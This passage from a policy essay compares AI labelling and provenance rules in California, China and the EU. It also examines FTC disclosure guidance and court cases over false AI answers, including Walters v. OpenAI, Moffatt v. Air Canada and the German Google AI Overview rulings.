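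Providers must hide data in the images, video and audio their systems make, as far as technically feasible. The data must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads this data. Anyone can upload a file or paste its address, and the tool reports whether that provider's system made or altered it. Neither duty covers text, so the act does not help someone reading a written AI answer.

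The original act also required providers to offer users the option of adding a visible label, but SB 1000 drops this requirement. Viewers in California now depend on somebody using the detection tool. SB 1000 lets companies rely on a third-party tool, and if many companies share one, viewers may have less guessing to do about which tool to try.

A 2025 amendment, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), will also require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, show it to users and let them view or download it. Platforms may not remove the data. The platform rules start on 1 January 2027 and those for camera makers a year later, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The ban on removal would reverse current practice, since all eight platforms in the Washington Post's test stripped the record from the video. Of the rules described here,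 the amendment comes closest to requiring a route to the original.

### China's labelling measures

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, alongside a mandatory technical standard. They require a visible or audible label on content that could confuse people, such as synthetic voices and faces, and a hidden label in the file's data that identifies the provider and the item. People who post AI-made content must declare it.

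Platforms have to check uploads and tell viewers, at one of three levels of certainty, whether the content is AI-generated. If they find the hidden label, they say that it is. If they find no label but the user has declared the content AI-generated, they say that it may be. If they have only their own detection, they say that they suspect it. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep records for at least six months. The records help the authorities trace a file, but viewers have no right to see them.

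The labelling measures don't require accuracy, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI services address it. The first draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, which is much easier to satisfy.

| Rules | Who must act | What the viewer can see or open | Must the content be accurate? |
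|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers and professional users | A notice on deepfakes and some text | No |
| California | Providers now, large platforms from 2027 | A free tool that reads hidden data; on platforms, the data itself from 2027 | No |
| China | Providers, platforms and people who post | A visible label | Not under the labelling measures; separate rules ask for steps to improve accuracy |

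### Why a link doesn't rescue a misleading advert

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has considered links for longer than any AI regulator, because online shops have often put unfavourable information behind them. It treats an advert as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decision. Its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* warns that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may look only at the headline.

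The FTC staff's 2013 guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures*, says that a disclosure, including one behind a link, can qualify a claim but can't contradict it. An advert for a "free phone" is still deceptive if it links to a page saying that the buyer must pay $20 a month for two years. Information essential to a claim, especially about cost, health or safety, belongs beside the claim. Lesser details can go behind a link, but its wording has to tell people what they will find and why it matters, so "details" or "terms" isn't enough. The guidance also tells advertisers to monitor how many people click and to change the design accordingly. It sets no minimum rate, but a company would struggle to argue that a link opened by one person in 100 had informed the rest.

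These rules clearly cover what an AI company says about its own product. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay over deceptive claims about its "AI lawyer". If a chatbot company advertised answers that people could rely on, a small-print warning that they may be wrong would probably not protect it. A false answer to one user's question is a harder case, because it isn't an advert and nobody at the company has seen it, so people who have sued over false answers have mostly used other laws.

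### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought. ChatGPT replied that the group had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The lawsuit did not involve Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 a state judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The judge's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, OpenAI's terms and interface warned of errors, and he knew from experience that the system sometimes made things up. The judge also found no evidence of negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. As a public figure, Walters had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly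 ignored the possibility that it was, and he couldn't. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

The warnings therefore helped OpenAI both as a reason for readers not to believe the answer and as a sign that the company had taken care. But the ruling is a weak guide to other cases because Riehl was close to an ideal reader. He had a copy of the lawsuit, established within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, and never published it. Most people who read a false statement about a stranger have no copy of the original and don't look for one. Another judge could easily rule differently if hundreds of customers had believed the answer. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

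### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a wrong chatbot answer that linked to the correct policy. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a web page where the airline stated that it did not give these refunds after travel.

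Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024 and awarded him about C$650 plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was right and another part wrong, and it held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

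A link was especially likely to work here, because the source was correct, short and one click away, and the customer had money at stake. He still didn't check it, or didn't notice the conflict, and the tribunal thought that was reasonable.

### A false AI Overview in Munich

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted an injunction against Google on 28 May 2026. When someone typed a local publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "yes", accused the publisher of dubious practices such as luring customers into subscriptions, listed warning signs and gave advice. The system had mixed in information about other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

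A reader who opened that page might well have noticed the mistake, but few people who see an overview open any cited source.

Google argued that the links showed readers that the content came from other websites, and that readers could check the overview against those pages and knew that they should, because nobody should trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a person who makes a false statement is normally liable even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to front-page headlines that make sense on their own, since many people read nothing else. The overview also made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers usually had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to go through every link themselves.

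The court's reasoning is very close to the FTC's on headlines, and the logs support its assumption about readers. The court did not decide how much a clear warning inside the overview would have counted, because it found none there.

The court also expected Google to do the checking, reasoning that it could have compared the overview with the pages behind it without contacting anybody. Google hadn't done so even after complaints. When the publisher's lawyers wrote on 2 February, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with one of the other companies. The court was willing to consider that a duty to check might begin only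 after a complaint, but it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. Ordinary search results are legally protected because they point to other people's statements. The Munich court treated the AI overview as Google's own statement, partly because no linked page connected the publisher with the other companies. The injunction carries a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach but gives the publisher no compensation. Taking down one overview isn't enough, because the system could generate a similar one at any time (SKW Schwarz, *KI Flash*, 2026). Google has announced that it will appeal (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026).

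### Berlin and Frankfurt

Four days later, a regional court in Berlin gave the links much more weight. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode using its trade marks when listing cheap imitations. The court dismissed the claim. It found that a reasonably attentive user understands from the many links, excerpts and preview images in the text that Google is summarising other people's content. Google therefore didn't need to distance itself from the content, and the court thought this would hold even if the AI text didn't expressly refer to its sources.

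The two courts applied different laws to different facts. The Berlin case turned on whether Google had used the trade marks in its own commercial communication. The AI texts in that case also stayed largely within what the ordinary search results said, as SKW Schwarz notes, whereas the Munich overview contained claims that no source had made. But the courts disagree about how much control Google has over its AI. The Berlin judges said that Google has no determining influence over what the AI summary contains, while the Munich judges said that only Google can influence the AI and its algorithms.

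Their assumptions about readers are easier to reconcile, because someone can know that an overview summarises other pages and still have no reason to open them. The Berlin reasoning would be worrying if a court applied it to a false statement, because links would then protect the company even if the linked pages didn't support the text.

In an earlier Frankfurt case, doctors objected to an AI overview about penis enlargement. The regional court ruled against them on 10 September 2025 because the text was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The court therefore expected readers to finish the overview, which takes less effort than opening a source. It also accepted that overviews reduce clicks to other websites. A false overview from a company as dominant as Google could therefore count as an unlawful obstacle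 to competition, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*.

### What each duty can do if few people open anything

Rules that put a visible notice on the content can work even if nobody clicks. The EU and China both require such notices, on deepfakes in the EU's case, while California has moved away from this approach by dropping the optional label. How well these rules work depends mostly on how many fakes get a label, so China's duty on everyone who posts looks stronger as written than the EU's duty on professionals, though people who want to deceive will often ignore either. Viewers also learn from a visible notice only that AI made the content. This gives chatbot users little help in judging whether an answer is right, since they already know a machine wrote it.

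Hidden marks and verification tools are mainly useful to platforms, journalists and researchers. Few ordinary viewers will upload a file to California's tools, but a platform that reads the hidden mark can label the post for everyone who sees it. The tests of social media suggest that platforms often fail to add these labels voluntarily, which is a good reason for California to require them.

Neither kind of rule makes an answer more accurate. Liability is the part of the law that gives a company a direct reason to check its answers, even if few readers check them. In Munich, one injured company with lawyers checked the answers, which thousands of readers probably hadn't done. The publishers could not have based their claim on the AI Act, because the court found that it allows at most a complaint to a regulator.

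### The case for labels and access

The rules are fairly cheap to follow. A provider can build the marking into its system once and apply it to billions of files, and California lets companies use someone else's verification tool. The cost is not trivial for small developers, who lost their exemption in September, but it is probably much lower than the cost of checking every output for truth.

Labels also interfere less with free expression. They leave the content in place and let readers decide, whereas a general duty of accuracy requires somebody to rule on what is true. Many people wouldn't want a government to do that on disputed questions about politics or medicine. American courts tend to accept compulsory factual disclosures in advertising more readily than bans on speech. China's retreat from its draft suggests that a strict duty is hard to impose even where free expression is a minor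 concern. I find the free-expression argument stronger for the people who read and write with AI than for the companies. The Munich court thought that offering AI search was mainly a business activity and only secondarily an exercise of free expression.

The best practical argument for keeping records is that they provide evidence in later disputes. Google generates new text for each search, so nobody can be sure of getting the same answer twice. In the Munich case, Google didn't accept that the overviews had appeared as the publishers said, and the publishers had to rely on emailed copies and a printout. A stored record with a time and an identifier would have settled the point. California requires this kind of data, but only for images, video and audio. The EU's mark covers text, but Article 50 requires it to show only that the text is artificial, so the rules produce very little evidence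 about AI answers.

### The case against

The main objection is that labels and links move responsibility to readers who won't check. OpenAI, Air Canada and Google all argued in court that the user had received a warning or could have looked at the source. Only OpenAI won on that point, but its case shows the danger of letting a warning or link reduce a company's liability when few readers act on either. The company then has less reason to spend money on accuracy.

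A second concern is that lawmakers who have passed a labelling law may feel they have dealt with misleading AI content and put off a stronger rule. Critics of contract disclosure have given a similar warning.

The first objection is about using labels as a defence, which a law can rule out. The AI Act's preamble says that meeting the transparency duties doesn't make a system's output lawful. The Munich court likewise let Google keep its links but still held it liable. Adding a similar sentence to every labelling law would be easy and would answer much of the objection.

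Relying on liability instead could lead companies to withdraw their products. Techdirt suggests that Google might withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if higher courts uphold the ruling, and that chatbot companies might leave altogether because they can't remove the AI answer without removing the product. That is possible, but when Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, it offered no evidence.

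A bigger weakness is that liability mostly protects people who know they have been harmed. A company that finds itself called a scam has a strong motive to sue and can print the page as evidence. A patient who relied on the wrong range for a liver test might never learn that the overview had misled them. If they did, they would have to prove what it said and that it made them ill.
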